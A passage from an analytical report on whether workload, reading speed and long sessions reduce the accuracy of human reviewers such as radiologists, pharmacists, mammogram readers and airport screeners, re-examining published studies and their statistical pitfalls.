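| Remote general radiologist, at night | 2.0% |
| On-site general radiologist, at night | 1.8% |
| On-site general radiologist, by day | 1.5% |
| On-site specialist, by day | 1.0% |

Row by row, distance adds 0.2 points to the discrepancy rate, night work adds 0.3 and lack of specialist training adds 0.5. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would combine these effects and make it look as though remote reading doubles the rate. Moving the night radiologist into the building would remove only the effect of distance, the smallest of the three. Hiring remote specialists would do more, and because a remote service can pool scans from many hospitals, it may be able to provide a specialist at hours when a single hospital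 could not.

Hospitals find the middle rows hard to fill in. Many teaching hospitals have trainees read scans at night and qualified radiologists re-read them in the morning, which gives an on-site discrepancy rate for the same hours. But trainees have less experience than the remote radiologists, so the comparison is biased in favour of remote reading. A study of 2.9 million teleradiology examinations is relevant to workload, but it compares remote readers only with one another.

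A better test would use radiologists who divide their week between home and hospital. Each radiologist would read the same mix of scans in both places, at the same hours and with the same access to records, and the hospital could randomly assign scans to home days and hospital days. If a blinded panel then re-read a sample, any remaining difference in errors would be due to location. Telephone access to the treating doctors should also stay the same, or the study would again mix the effect of that access with the effect of location.

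## Do reviewers miss more when they handle more items or work faster?

Many reviewers work much faster than the supervising pharmacists in North Dakota, and most published studies report that busy reviewers make more errors. But several of these studies compare busy shifts with quiet ones, and a busy shift will contain more errors even if the reviewer is just as accurate, because the reviewer handles more items.

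### Errors per shift and errors per item

Suppose a radiologist misreads 1 scan in every 1,000, no matter how busy the shift is. The radiologist will make about 2 errors over 100 quiet shifts of 20 scans each and about 10 over 100 busy shifts of 100 scans each. The average shift has 60 scans, but the average shift with an error has about 87. Someone who saw only those two averages might advise the radiologist to read fewer scans per shift, although the extra scans had no effect on accuracy.

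The size of this gap is easy to predict. If errors are rare and every item carries the same risk, a shift's chance of containing an error is proportional to its number of items. Weighting each shift by its number of items gives

average size of a shift with an error = m + s²/m

where m is the average size of all shifts and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. In the example, m is 60 and s is 40, which gives 87. The more uneven the workload, the bigger the gap. If reviewers really do get worse on busy days, shifts with an error should be larger still, so the formula gives a baseline for judging the published figures.

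*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026) gives discrepancy rates per scan and per shift for the same trainees. Consultants disagreed with 144 of the trainees' 993 overnight reports, which is 14.5% of scans or 6.9 discrepancies per shift. If each trainee had read twice as many scans per shift with the same accuracy, the rate per shift would have doubled and the rate per scan would have stayed at 14.5%.

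### Three million scans

The largest study of workload in remote radiology has this problem. Tarek Hanna of Emory University and colleagues analyzed a teleradiology practice's quality records from 2015, according to Health Imaging's *Long hours, high volumes escalate likelihood of radiologist error*. A committee reviewed disagreements between the practice's preliminary reports and the hospitals' final ones, and others found by the practice's own checks. It counted 4,294 major discrepancies in 2,922,377 examinations, or 1.5 per 1,000.

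The average shift had 67.6 examinations, with a standard deviation of 60.24, while the average shift with a major discrepancy had 118.96. Equal accuracy at every workload would produce almost exactly this difference, so it is not strong evidence that heavy workloads cause errors. If every examination carried the same risk, the formula above, which does not come from the study, predicts an average of 121 for shifts with a major discrepancy. That is slightly too high because a shift with two discrepancies counts only once, and correcting for this with a plausible spread of shift sizes lowers the prediction to about 117. If the risk per examination had doubled whenever the volume doubled, the average would have been around 155.

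Workload could still reduce accuracy. Busy shifts may have contained easier examinations, or the practice's quickest readers may also have been its best, and either could hide a decline in individual readers' accuracy. But the difference in volume, the study's most striking result, is not evidence of such a decline.

The results on pace and shift length have the same weakness. Radiologists read an average of 13 examinations an hour in shifts with a major discrepancy and about 11 in shifts without one. A faster pace usually means more examinations in a shift, and so more chances of an error. If pace and shift length varied independently and radiologists were equally accurate in every shift, the shifts with a discrepancy would average about 15 examinations an hour, more than the 13 the study found.

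Health Imaging reports that shifts with a discrepancy lasted 8.97 hours on average, against 7.98 hours for the others. If every hour carried the same risk, shifts with a discrepancy would be expected to average about 8.9 hours. The study's abstract instead gives 8.97 hours as the average time into the shift at which errors happened, and *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a review from November 2025, repeats that version. Health Imaging's version is more plausible, because the average shift lasted only about eight hours.

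Hanna and colleagues also found that discrepancies were more common late in a shift and peaked after the tenth hour. However, they reported the number of discrepancies rather than the rate per examination read in each hour, so their comparison can't show whether radiologists became less accurate as the shift went on or the number of examinations they read changed.

### One department, counted two ways

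Health Imaging's *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts* describes a comparison of shifts with and without errors at an American neuroradiology department, where doctors read scans of the brain and spine. Radiologists there read an average of 46.58 scans on shifts with an error and 34.09 on error-free shifts.

*Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2023) instead compared scans from the same department, 564 with a known error and 1,019 without one, matched by radiologist and type of scan. On average, the radiologist had read 50.0 scans in the shift for scans with errors and 45.4 for those without.

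The correctly read scans came from shifts averaging 45.4 scans, compared with 34.09 for error-free shifts, because a randomly chosen scan is more likely to come from a busy shift. Using these scans as controls instead of error-free shifts removes almost two-thirds of the workload gap between errors and controls. The remaining difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after Ivanovic and colleagues adjusted for reading time, weekend work, the presence of trainees and whether the patient was in hospital. Workload seems to matter in this department, but much less than the comparison by shift suggests.

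Comparing radiologists with themselves does not solve the problem either. AuntMinnie's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* describes a Dutch study of 49 errors in CT reports that were later corrected. On the days they made those errors, the radiologists did 121% of their average daily work. But busier days give more chances for error, so a radiologist with constant accuracy would produce the same figure if the standard deviation of their daily workload were 46% of the average. That is a lot of variation for ordinary office days, so part of the excess may reflect lower accuracy on busy days. In 15 of the 49 cases, the radiologist had done less work than usual.

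### Errors per thousand scans

The clearest way to avoid this problem is to divide the errors at each workload by the number of scans read at that workload. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, did this with the same department's records for 2014 to 2020. They excluded shifts with ten or fewer scans and found 643 errors in the rest, or 2.36 per 1,000 scans. They then grouped the shifts in several ways, two of which appear here.

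| Three groups: scans per shift | Errors per 1,000 scans | Four groups: scans per shift | Errors per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 19 | 1.34 | 11 to 24 | 1.59 |
| 20 to 28 | 1.88 | 25 to 66 | 2.44 |
| 29 or more | 2.6 | 67 to 90 | 3.03 |
| | | 91 or more | 2.07 |

The error rate per scan rises with the number of scans per shift across the first three of the four groups, then falls in the last. Ivanovic and colleagues attribute the fall to the small number of shifts in that group. The rise is fairly gradual. From the first group to the third, scans per shift roughly quadruple, while the error rate a little less than doubles. Errors per shift increase between seven- and eightfold, mostly because there are more scans.

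The paper makes two arithmetic mistakes that exaggerate the result. It describes the error rate at 67 to 90 scans (3.03) as 226% higher than the rate at 19 or fewer (1.34), but it is 2.26 times as high, which is 126% higher. The paper also estimates that limiting shifts to 19 scans could reduce errors by 57%, but going from 2.36 to 1.34 is a 43% reduction, and 57% is the share of errors that would remain. Even the 43% reduction would occur only if volume itself caused the whole difference.

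The department found only some of its errors. On each clinical shift, a computer gave each neuroradiologist three randomly chosen scans to re-review, and staff also examined every report that was later amended. Other neuroradiologists then reviewed the suspected errors and agreed on a score. Ivanovic and colleagues note that published rates of major error in radiology range from 2% to 6%, while the rate in this department's log was 0.24%. If the department was typical, it found between 1 in 8 and 1 in 25 of its errors.

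A low share of errors found would distort the comparison only if that share varied with workload, and it may have. Patients in hospital often have another scan within days, which gives a second radiologist the chance to notice an earlier miss. If busy shifts included more of these patients, a larger share of the errors made on those shifts would have been found, and the table would overstate the effect of volume.

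Case difficulty probably biases the results in the opposite direction. Ivanovic and colleagues suggest that busy shifts may contain more simple scans, such as a normal head CT, and fewer complex MRIs. Accuracy on scans of equal difficulty would then fall more steeply than the table shows. They considered it practically impossible to grade the difficulty of each of the more than 250,000 scans.

The table also doesn't show a safe limit. Shifts ran from 6 to 12 hours, so 25 scans could mean a fast pace in a short shift or a slow pace in a long one. Ivanovic and colleagues also chose the cutoffs between groups that gave the most statistically significant overall result, which tends to exaggerate differences. The difference between shifts with 19 or fewer scans and those with 20 to 28 could easily be due to chance. The researchers recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans a shift, but the evidence for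 that range is much weaker than the evidence for the general upward trend.

Radiology Business' *High-volume shifts associated with increased discrepancy rates among radiology residents* describes a study of more than 4,500 scans from trainees' weekend shifts at Duke University Hospital. For each CT of the abdomen, with or without the chest, the researchers counted the CTs that the trainee had read within 30 minutes before or after it. Significant or urgent discrepancies were more likely when this number was high, and the odds of a miss were nearly three times as high on busier shifts.

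This effect is much larger than in the neuroradiology department, possibly because trainees have less experience to rely on when they are rushed. But a hospital's busiest half hour may also bring harder scans and more calls from surgeons, for example when the victims of a serious car crash arrive. Duke responded partly by adding a coordinator to handle phone calls at peak hours, which would reduce interruptions even if the number of scans stayed the same.

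More recent figures for junior radiologists are inconclusive. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025), junior radiologists at one hospital wrote 26 emergency reports an hour by day and 20 at night. A somewhat smaller share of the night reports needed correction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper gives the slower pace as one possible reason for the difference, along with the 24 hours of rest that the hospital required before a night shift.

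### Reading at double speed

All these studies observed workloads as they occurred, but in a pilot experiment at a teaching hospital, researchers controlled the reading speed. They chose 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, graded them by difficulty and established how long each of five qualified radiologists normally took to read a scan. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed.

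The radiologists had major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed. With so few cases, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 30 percentage points. That range is calculated as if the 60 readings at each speed were independent, although they came from only five people. The radiologists also knew they were taking part in a test. The results count misses but not false alarms, so working faster may only have made the radiologists require stronger evidence before reporting a finding.

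Still, this is the best evidence that speed itself can cause misses, because the same people read comparable scans at two speeds. The finding applies to a sudden doubling of pace on difficult images. Extra time probably helps only up to a point. In one laboratory test, radiologists missed more cancers on chest X-rays when they saw the image for one second than for four, but unlimited time was little better than four seconds.

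In a 2019 analysis, Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin concluded that many things influence diagnostic accuracy and "the speed of interpretation is not one of them," according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* They pointed out that most studies of this question used a few radiologists reading a few scans. They also noted that radiologists tend to read faster, and some argue more accurately, when interpreting the kind of scans they trained for.

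Their criticism of the evidence is fair, but it doesn't support such a confident conclusion. If the studies are too small to detect an effect of speed, they can't rule one out either. Comparing fast radiologists with slow ones also doesn't show how speeding up affects any one of them. A specialist in brain imaging may well read a brain scan faster and better than a generalist, and still miss more when told to finish in half the usual time. The comparison is useful to an employer deciding whom to hire, but deciding how much work to give each person requires knowing what happens when the same person speeds up.

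Stefan Lazic, a London radiologist, looked for such an effect in ordinary work and found none. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020), he matched each of 57 missed findings from his hospital's discrepancy meetings with a scan the same person had read correctly. The matched scans showed the same part of the body, were taken for the same kind of reason, and were read at about the same time of day.

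| | Average minutes, scan with a missed finding | Average minutes, matched scan |
|---|---|---|
| CT (27 pairs) | 25.8 | 25.0 |
| X-ray (30 pairs) | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The matching is good, but the reading times vary so much that the study had little chance of detecting a difference. For CT, the figures are consistent with radiologists having spent anywhere from 8 minutes less to nearly 10 minutes more on the scans they got wrong. The X-ray times are even less informative. The study measured reading time from opening the scan to signing the report, so it would include interruptions such as phone calls.

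In Ivanovic and colleagues' comparison of matched scans, radiologists had spent longer on the scans they got wrong (16.3 minutes on average) than on the ones they got right (14.8 minutes). The difference was significant only after adjustment for shift volume and the other factors. These times ran from the completion of the previous report, so they included any break, conversation or interruption in between.

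Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* reports the researchers' explanation that complex scans and interruptions may both lengthen readings and lead to errors. This seems right, because a patient with three overlapping problems takes longer to report and is easier to get wrong. Slower readings would therefore contain more errors even if extra time improved accuracy on every scan. Matching scans by type doesn't remove this difference, because two brain MRIs can vary enormously in difficulty. A manager who used reading times to find careless radiologists might blame the ones who took the hard cases.

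Speed may also affect some errors more than others. In *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology*, Patel, Stanton and colleagues (2019) sorted 254 errors into overlooked findings and misjudged ones. Radiologists were reading 6.01 cases an hour when they overlooked a finding and 5.03 when they misjudged one, which fits the idea that hurrying cuts the search short. But misjudgements were more common on MRI than on CT, and MRI scans tend to take longer to read, so the type of scan may explain part of the difference in pace. The study includes no correctly read scans, so it can't show whether either kind of error becomes more common as pace increases.

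### Ninety-two errors in Houston

The best-known figures for pharmacists come from a large Houston hospital, where 50 pharmacists checked 1,887,751 medication orders in a year. The hospital's voluntary reporting system recorded 92 errors, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders. In Pharmacy Times' *What makes pharmacist mistakes more likely*, errors per 100 shifts rise more than fourfold from the lowest of three workload levels to the highest.

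These rates are per shift, so the last column below converts them to rates per order. The conversion assumes that each shift belonged to one pharmacist and that 150, 300 and 500 orders were typical of the three levels.

| Orders per pharmacist per shift | Errors per 100 shifts | Errors per 100,000 orders, if a shift is one pharmacist's |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 2.58 | 17 |
| 201 to 400 | 8.44 | 28 |
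| Over 400 | 11.11 | 22 |

The results can't be right, because all three are several times the overall rate of 4.87. This is probably because a "shift" in these figures means a shift of the whole pharmacy. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, a thesis on the same data, defines workload as the average number of orders per pharmacist per shift, which suggests that the researchers classified each shift by the average for everyone on duty. The data run from July 2011 to June 2012, which is 1,098 shifts at three a day. That gives 8.4 errors per 100 shifts, which fits well with the published rates. The pharmacy would have handled about 1,700 orders per shift, enough for five or six pharmacists.

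The correct error rate per order therefore depends on how many pharmacists were on duty at each workload level. If that number was constant, every rate in the last column is too high by the same factor, and comparisons between workload levels still hold. The error rate per order would then be about 30% higher at the highest workload than at the lowest, with a peak in the middle. The fourfold increase in errors per shift would mostly reflect the larger number of orders.

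The number of pharmacists almost certainly varied between shifts. Suppose the quietest shifts were nights with two pharmacists checking 150 orders each, and the busiest had seven pharmacists checking 450 each. These staffing numbers are invented. The error rate would then be 8.6 per 100,000 orders on the quiet shifts and 3.5 on the busy ones, so pharmacists would appear more accurate when busy. The published rates are compatible with either pattern.

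Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015) quotes the researchers as saying that the risk of errors was highest above 400 orders per pharmacist per shift. That is true of the risk that a shift will contain an error, but the study doesn't show that any single order was more likely to go wrong. The researchers called for further work to find a safe number of orders per hour. The 92 errors also include only those that someone chose to report, and in the Sydney audit reported errors were a tiny fraction of the total. A busy pharmacist has less time to file a report, which could hide a real decline in accuracy.

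### What busy pharmacists stop querying

*Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services* (Shao, Chan and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by dividing its counts by the number of prescriptions. The study followed two large medical centres in Taiwan from 2012 to 2018. Their pharmacists dispensed medicines and reviewed prescriptions, handling an average of 52 prescriptions per working day. When they thought a prescription was wrong, they sent the doctor a suggestion. They did this an average of 30 times per 10,000 prescriptions.

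In months when each pharmacist handled one more prescription a day, they made about 2% fewer suggestions per 10,000 prescriptions. Over the seven years, the daily workload fell from 53 to 47 and the suggestion rate rose by 12%. In those years the hospitals also improved the prescribing software that helped pharmacists find problems, so the lighter workload may not explain the whole increase. Workload also varied little from month to month, so we can't use the 2% figure to predict what would happen if workload doubled.

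The suggestion rate measures how often pharmacists raise a query, so a fall could mean that they are missing real problems or just raising fewer false alarms. The doctors' replies give some indication of which. With one more prescription a day, the suggestions that doctors accepted fell by 1.6%, while those they rejected fell by 6.4%. Busy pharmacists seem to have dropped mostly doubtful queries, as one would expect if they had raised their decision threshold, but they appear to have dropped some useful ones as well. Doctors can also be wrong to reject a suggestion. Suggestions about problems that the software had already flagged fell by more than 4%, so an automatic alert doesn't guarantee that a busy reviewer will follow it up.

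Shao and colleagues also looked at recorded dispensing errors. Higher workloads went with fewer errors per prescription from 2012 to 2015 and slightly more from 2016 to 2018. This inconsistency is probably due to the records. One hospital logged about 13 dispensing errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the other about 1, although they had the same reporting system and almost the same workload. A difference in what pharmacists write down is a much more plausible explanation than a tenfold difference in their accuracy.

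### Checking prescriptions in the laboratory

Researchers who plant errors don't have to rely on anyone's records. In *Workload, Error Detection, and Experienced Stress in a Simulated Pharmacy Verification Task*, Reilley, Grasha and Schafer (2002) trained 102 college-age people to check prescriptions in a mock pharmacy. Some had two hours to check 72 orders (100 seconds each), and others had the same time to check 120 (60 seconds each).

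Accuracy was modestly lower with the heavier load. Detection rates varied widely in the busier group, who had particular trouble with data-entry mistakes, where the information in the computer does not match the prescription. Both groups worked for two hours, so fatigue from longer hours can't explain the difference. Reilley and colleagues also used a known set of errors and could measure false alarms as well as misses, which was not possible in any of the hospital studies.

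The participants were not pharmacists, however, and experience may protect against overload. In *The effects of mental workload on medicines safety* (Family, 2013), 104 community pharmacists and 93 pharmacy students checked dispensed medicines for errors. Some worked with distractions or had to do a second task at the same time. Students who reported a high mental workload caught fewer errors, but pharmacists who reported one did not. Distractions made the work feel harder but did not reduce the number of errors caught. The students had some experience, though. *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies*, a systematic review from June 2026, notes that they had worked in a pharmacy and passed their dispensing exams.

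Family measured how hard participants felt they were working, while Reilley and colleagues varied how many orders participants had to check. In the mock pharmacy, people with 120 orders caught fewer errors than those with 72 but did not report a significantly higher workload or a worse mood. So if a company relies on its reviewers to say when the queue is moving too fast, they may not speak up until well after accuracy has begun to fall.

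## Does accuracy fall as the hours pass?

In a study of more than a million women's mammograms, breast screening experts in England became quicker and raised fewer false alarms the longer they went on, with no clear fall in the number of cancers they found. Since the Second World War, psychologists have instead expected reviewers to get worse over a long session, even if the pace of work never changes, and several industries limit how long a person may search images without a break.

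### Radar screens and a clock

During World War II, British aircrews over the Bay of Biscay hunted German submarines by watching a radar screen for small blips. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes them as highly trained and obviously motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. A 1944 Royal Air Force report found that performance dropped after about 30 minutes in crews looking for submarines and 45 minutes in those looking for aircraft.

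The air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. His observers spent two hours watching a clock hand that moved in regular steps, and had to report its occasional jumps of two steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists now call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth advised limiting this kind of work to 30 minutes at a time. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, he could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but urging people to concentrate had no effect.

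Observers may detect fewer signals over time because they become worse at telling real signals from harmless ones, or because they raise their decision threshold and report only the obvious signals. If only the threshold rises, false alarms fall too. Psychologists still disagree about which cause matters more. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that observers had become worse at telling real signals from harmless ones in most of them. Critics reply that false alarms in many experiments are already close to zero, so a higher threshold increases missed signals without noticeably reducing false alarms, which looks like a loss of ability.

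The clock task also differs from most review work because an observer who glances away during a double jump can't go back to it, whereas a mammogram or a prescription stays on the screen. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. According to a report from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, one early critic noted that even for radar, the steep early drop had never appeared in close simulations of the job.

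### A million mammograms

In English breast screening, two experts examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work through batches of 30 to 50 women, usually in the same order. The trial protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, points out that both experts would therefore be most tired when reading the same women's mammograms. So the researchers had the second expert read some batches in reverse. If tiredness caused misses, a fresh reader would catch some of the cancers that a tired one had overlooked.

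Reversing the reading order made no difference to cancer detection. Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* (2016) reports that screening found cancer in 0.88% of women whose mammograms the experts read in opposite orders and 0.87% of the others. But the typical batch covered only 35 women, and many experts finish reading that many mammograms in well under an hour.

Experts often read several batches in a row. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studies these longer sessions using the trial's time-stamped records of decisions by 360 experts on 1,069,566 women. The researchers counted how many women each expert had assessed since their last break, defined as 20 minutes without entering a decision. The table gives the values from their statistical model.

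| Cases since last break | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Mean seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.66% | 7.1 | 73.7 |
| 40 | 3.99% | 7.0 | 64.0 |
| 100 | 3.69% | 6.8 | 60.6 |
| 200 | 3.24% | 6.4 | 55.1 |

Recalls fell by almost a third, and by the end the experts were spending a quarter less time on each woman. The change in cancers found was not statistically significant. Most experts took about two hours to get through 200 cases, four times Mackworth's limit.

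Recalls fell during a session whether experts worked down the list or, in the reversed batches, up it, so the cause was probably the experts and not the women. If recalls had fallen because the women at the top of each list had mammograms that were harder to judge, experts working up the list would have recalled more women as the session went on. This comparison covers only the first 60 positions in a batch. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also found that recalls fell within sessions of similar length, so the pattern didn't arise because experts who chose long sessions were quicker and recalled fewer women anyway.

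The phrase "no significant change" makes the cancer column sound more reassuring than it is. The fitted rate falls by 9% between the second case and the two-hundredth, and the uncertainty reported in Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' supplement implies that the true change could be anything from a fall of about 20% to a rise of 3%. The estimate also depends on what counts as a break. The fitted rate falls by only 4% if a break has to last an hour, and rises slightly if ten minutes is enough. Few sessions came close to 200 cases, so the study provides much better evidence about the first hour than about the third.

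### The same shift in Norway

In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) examined 2,937,312 readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists. The radiologists sped up as they worked through a batch, and the share of readings in which they flagged a healthy woman fell from 5.4% at the tenth case to 3.9% at the two-hundredth. (In Norway, radiologists discuss flagged cases before deciding on a recall.) But they also found fewer cancers, with the rate falling from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings, and their estimated detection rate fell from 88.6% to 84.8%.

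The Norwegian data have weaknesses that the English data do not. Radiologists could re-sort the list, and nobody reversed the order. Colleagues sometimes seem to have told them about suspicious cases, which they then read first, so cancers were almost twice as common in the first three positions as after the sixty-sixth. Backmann and colleagues excluded those three positions from their model, but some bias could remain at the tenth position. The detection rate also leaves out any cancer that both radiologists missed.

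Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries raised their threshold for recalling women as they went on. Some healthy women's mammograms look more suspicious than some cancers, so a stricter reader recalls many fewer healthy women but also misses a few women with faint signs of cancer. The number of additional cancers missed depends on the starting threshold. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think English experts recall women so readily that they can become stricter and miss very few more cancers.

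A rough calculation, not in either study, suggests that the two countries may not differ. It assumes the simplest version of signal detection theory, in which suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for healthy women and women with cancer. It estimates how far the threshold moved by using the fall in false alarms, then predicts the fall in detection from that shift.

| | False alarm rate, early and late | Detection rate, early | Detection rate, late, if only the threshold moved | Detection rate, late, in the study's model |
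|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, cases 2 and 200 | 4.0%, 2.6% | 70% | 63% | 64% |
| Norway, cases 10 and 200 | 5.2%, 3.8% | 88.6% | 85.5% | 84.8% |

(The English detection rate is lower partly because it counts cancers that came to light within three years of screening.)

In both countries, a change in threshold alone predicts almost exactly the fall estimated by the study's own model. The match for England is partly luck, because the estimate varies a lot with how a break is defined. Still, most likely the experts in both countries became stricter and missed a few more cancers as a result, a loss too small for the English study to distinguish from chance. There is little sign in either country that they became worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

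Taken at face value, the English figures imply that by the two-hundredth case an expert recalls 14 fewer women per 1,000 than at the start and finds 0.7 fewer cancers per 1,000, so about 20 healthy women avoid further tests for each extra cancer missed. A screening programme might accept that trade-off, but where a miss would be catastrophic, such a change in a reviewer's decisions should not go unnoticed.

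### Harder images, shorter limits

Results from other images are less favourable. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six experiments in which radiologists read sets with unusually many abnormal cases. According to Backmann and colleagues, detection and false alarms both fell over sets of 100 chest X-rays, 60 bone X-rays or 100 chest CT scans, but not over sets of 27 to 50 mammograms. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a training study of a fast type of breast MRI, found that overall accuracy tended to worsen when people read more than 50 scans in one batch. It suggests that these scans tire readers sooner because each contains more images than a mammogram.

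Eye-tracking gives an earlier warning, but of tiredness rather than lower accuracy. Backmann and colleagues cite a study in which 13 radiologists read batches of 40 examinations by tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin slices. They blinked more, a sign of tiredness, after about 20 examinations, or roughly 23 minutes. A tired radiologist may still find the cancer, so the result can't be used to set a limit on session length.

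### Twenty minutes or an hour at the airport

European rules require airport security officers to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes of searching X-ray images. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) write that this limit did not come from research on X-ray images and probably derives from laboratory work on vigilance. They tested it for four months at an international airport, where screeners worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. One randomly assigned group kept to the 20-minute limit, while the other could work for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if tired.

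The two groups caught almost the same share of the fictitious weapons that the system projected into bags, 85.5% in the longer sessions and 85.7% in the shorter ones. With only 41 screeners in the analysis, the study could have missed a difference of about four percentage points. The sessions also differed less in length than the rules suggest, because the group with the 60-minute limit averaged 35 minutes. The result therefore mainly supports extending sessions from 20 minutes to 30 or 40, as Buser and colleagues recommend.

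Within the longer sessions, detection held steady at low and average workloads but declined over time when screeners handled many bags per minute. An earlier airport study that Buser and colleagues describe found the same pattern. Screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of projected threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Detection did not decline at slower speeds.

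This suggests that pace and time on task reduce accuracy more together than either does alone. However, Buser and colleagues measured workload by the number of images a screener processed per minute, which depends on the screener's own speed as well as the length of the queue. A screener rushing to finish would count as having a high workload even if few passengers were waiting.

### Nights, long shifts and lost sleep

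A break resets time on task but not the other causes of tiredness. A radiologist who has just taken a break may still be in the eleventh hour of a shift, at four in the morning, after too little sleep. The English study provides almost no evidence about radiologists in that state.

Lost sleep impairs people from the start of a task, so shorter sessions would not solve that problem. In a standard test, a person presses a button as soon as a timer appears. *The vigilance decrement* reports that people respond noticeably worse after losing about four hours' sleep, even in a three-minute version.

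Some evidence suggests that very long shifts also reduce accuracy. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of 8,062 scans that ten trainees read during shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies affected 2% of reports from the last two hours and 1% of earlier ones. This is better evidence than the late-shift peak in the large teleradiology study because it is a rate per report rather than a count. But the time of day, or a different mix of cases in the last two hours, could also explain the difference.

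Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University compared 97,671 mammograms read by 18 radiologists at different times of day, according to The Hospitalist. Among radiologists with less than five years' experience after training, the odds of a false alarm rose by about 12% an hour for tomosynthesis and 9% an hour for ordinary mammograms. At 12% an hour, the odds would be roughly two and a half times as high after eight hours. The odds barely changed for experienced radiologists.

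For tomosynthesis, the less experienced radiologists kept finding cancers at about the same rate, but with more false alarms. They had therefore become worse at telling cancers from harmless findings, which is a more serious decline than the change of threshold in England. The researchers suggest that these radiologists were compensating for fatigue by flagging more mammograms as suspicious. The researchers knew the time of day but not when each radiologist started work, and they did not randomise which mammograms were read late, so other explanations remain possible.

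A reviewer's threshold for flagging can evidently rise or fall during a day. Backmann and colleagues cite their earlier Norwegian study, in which both detection and false alarms fell as the day went on. An employer who tracks only the number of flags could mistake fatigue for care when flags rise, or for efficiency when they fall.

The evidence on night work is mixed. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a Shanghai hospital where senior radiologists corrected 21.9% of junior colleagues' emergency reports at night and 25.1% by day. If that small difference is real, the slower pace at night doesn't fully explain it. In the first part of each shift, juniors wrote about 30 reports an hour both by day and by night, yet seniors corrected 28.9% of the daytime reports and 22.9% of the night ones. The hospital gives radiologists a day of rest before a night shift,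 caps shifts at 12 hours, and gives them 48 hours off afterwards, which may have protected them from fatigue.

Corrections also became rarer later in both shifts, falling from 22.9% to 19.0% at night. That could mean the juniors improved, or that the seniors were tired too and missed more errors. For example, if juniors made clinically important errors in a hypothetical 30% of reports all night, the correction rate would fall by the same amount if the seniors' detection rate dropped from 76% to 63%. The correction rate is therefore evidence that the juniors stayed accurate only if the seniors did too.

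The Shanghai paper cites an American study of body CT scans that found more errors at night, especially in the later hours. Radiologists in that study worked far more slowly than those in Shanghai, where even the quietest night had about six and a half times as many reports per hour. A light workload evidently does not guarantee accuracy at night. The difference in rest rules could plausibly explain the conflicting results, though nobody has tested this directly.

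### Pace, skill and the freedom to stop

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer several reasons why the experts held up better than Mackworth's observers. The experts could look at each image for as long as they needed, were highly skilled, and chose when to rest.

Control over pace has the best support. It fits Broadbent's conclusion about signals that stay in view and the airport results, where detection declined only when screeners were working fast. An expert who reaches a difficult mammogram at the end of a session can still spend five minutes on it. But people who control their own pace don't always keep it steady. English experts sped up without anyone telling them to, and in Norway the median time per case fell from 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 seconds at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in cancers found.

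Expertise does not always prevent a decline in performance. In the Brown study, experienced radiologists stayed steady through the day while their junior colleagues did not. But the wartime radar operators declined even though they were well trained, and so did the Norwegian radiologists, who did the same job as the English ones.

The evidence that breaks improve accuracy is weak. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners search simulated baggage images for an hour, some with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and some with none. Performance did not fall in either group, though those who worked straight through reported more distress. In the English data, breaks mainly reversed the fall in experts' willingness to recall women. Experts recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day, and after their recall rate had fallen, a shorter break brought it most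 of the way back up. A break may therefore help when an employer wants reviewers to become more suspicious again, even if it doesn't make them more accurate.

Letting experts choose when to take a break may also have affected who appears late in the data. An expert who felt exhausted after 80 mammograms could stop, so those who reached case 200 were presumably the ones who still felt able to continue. The study therefore can't show what would have happened if everyone had been made to continue. The experts also did this work only part of the time. On average, each read mammograms from about 6,000 women during the trial year, which took roughly 115 hours. A full-time content moderator may spend that long reviewing content in three or four weeks.

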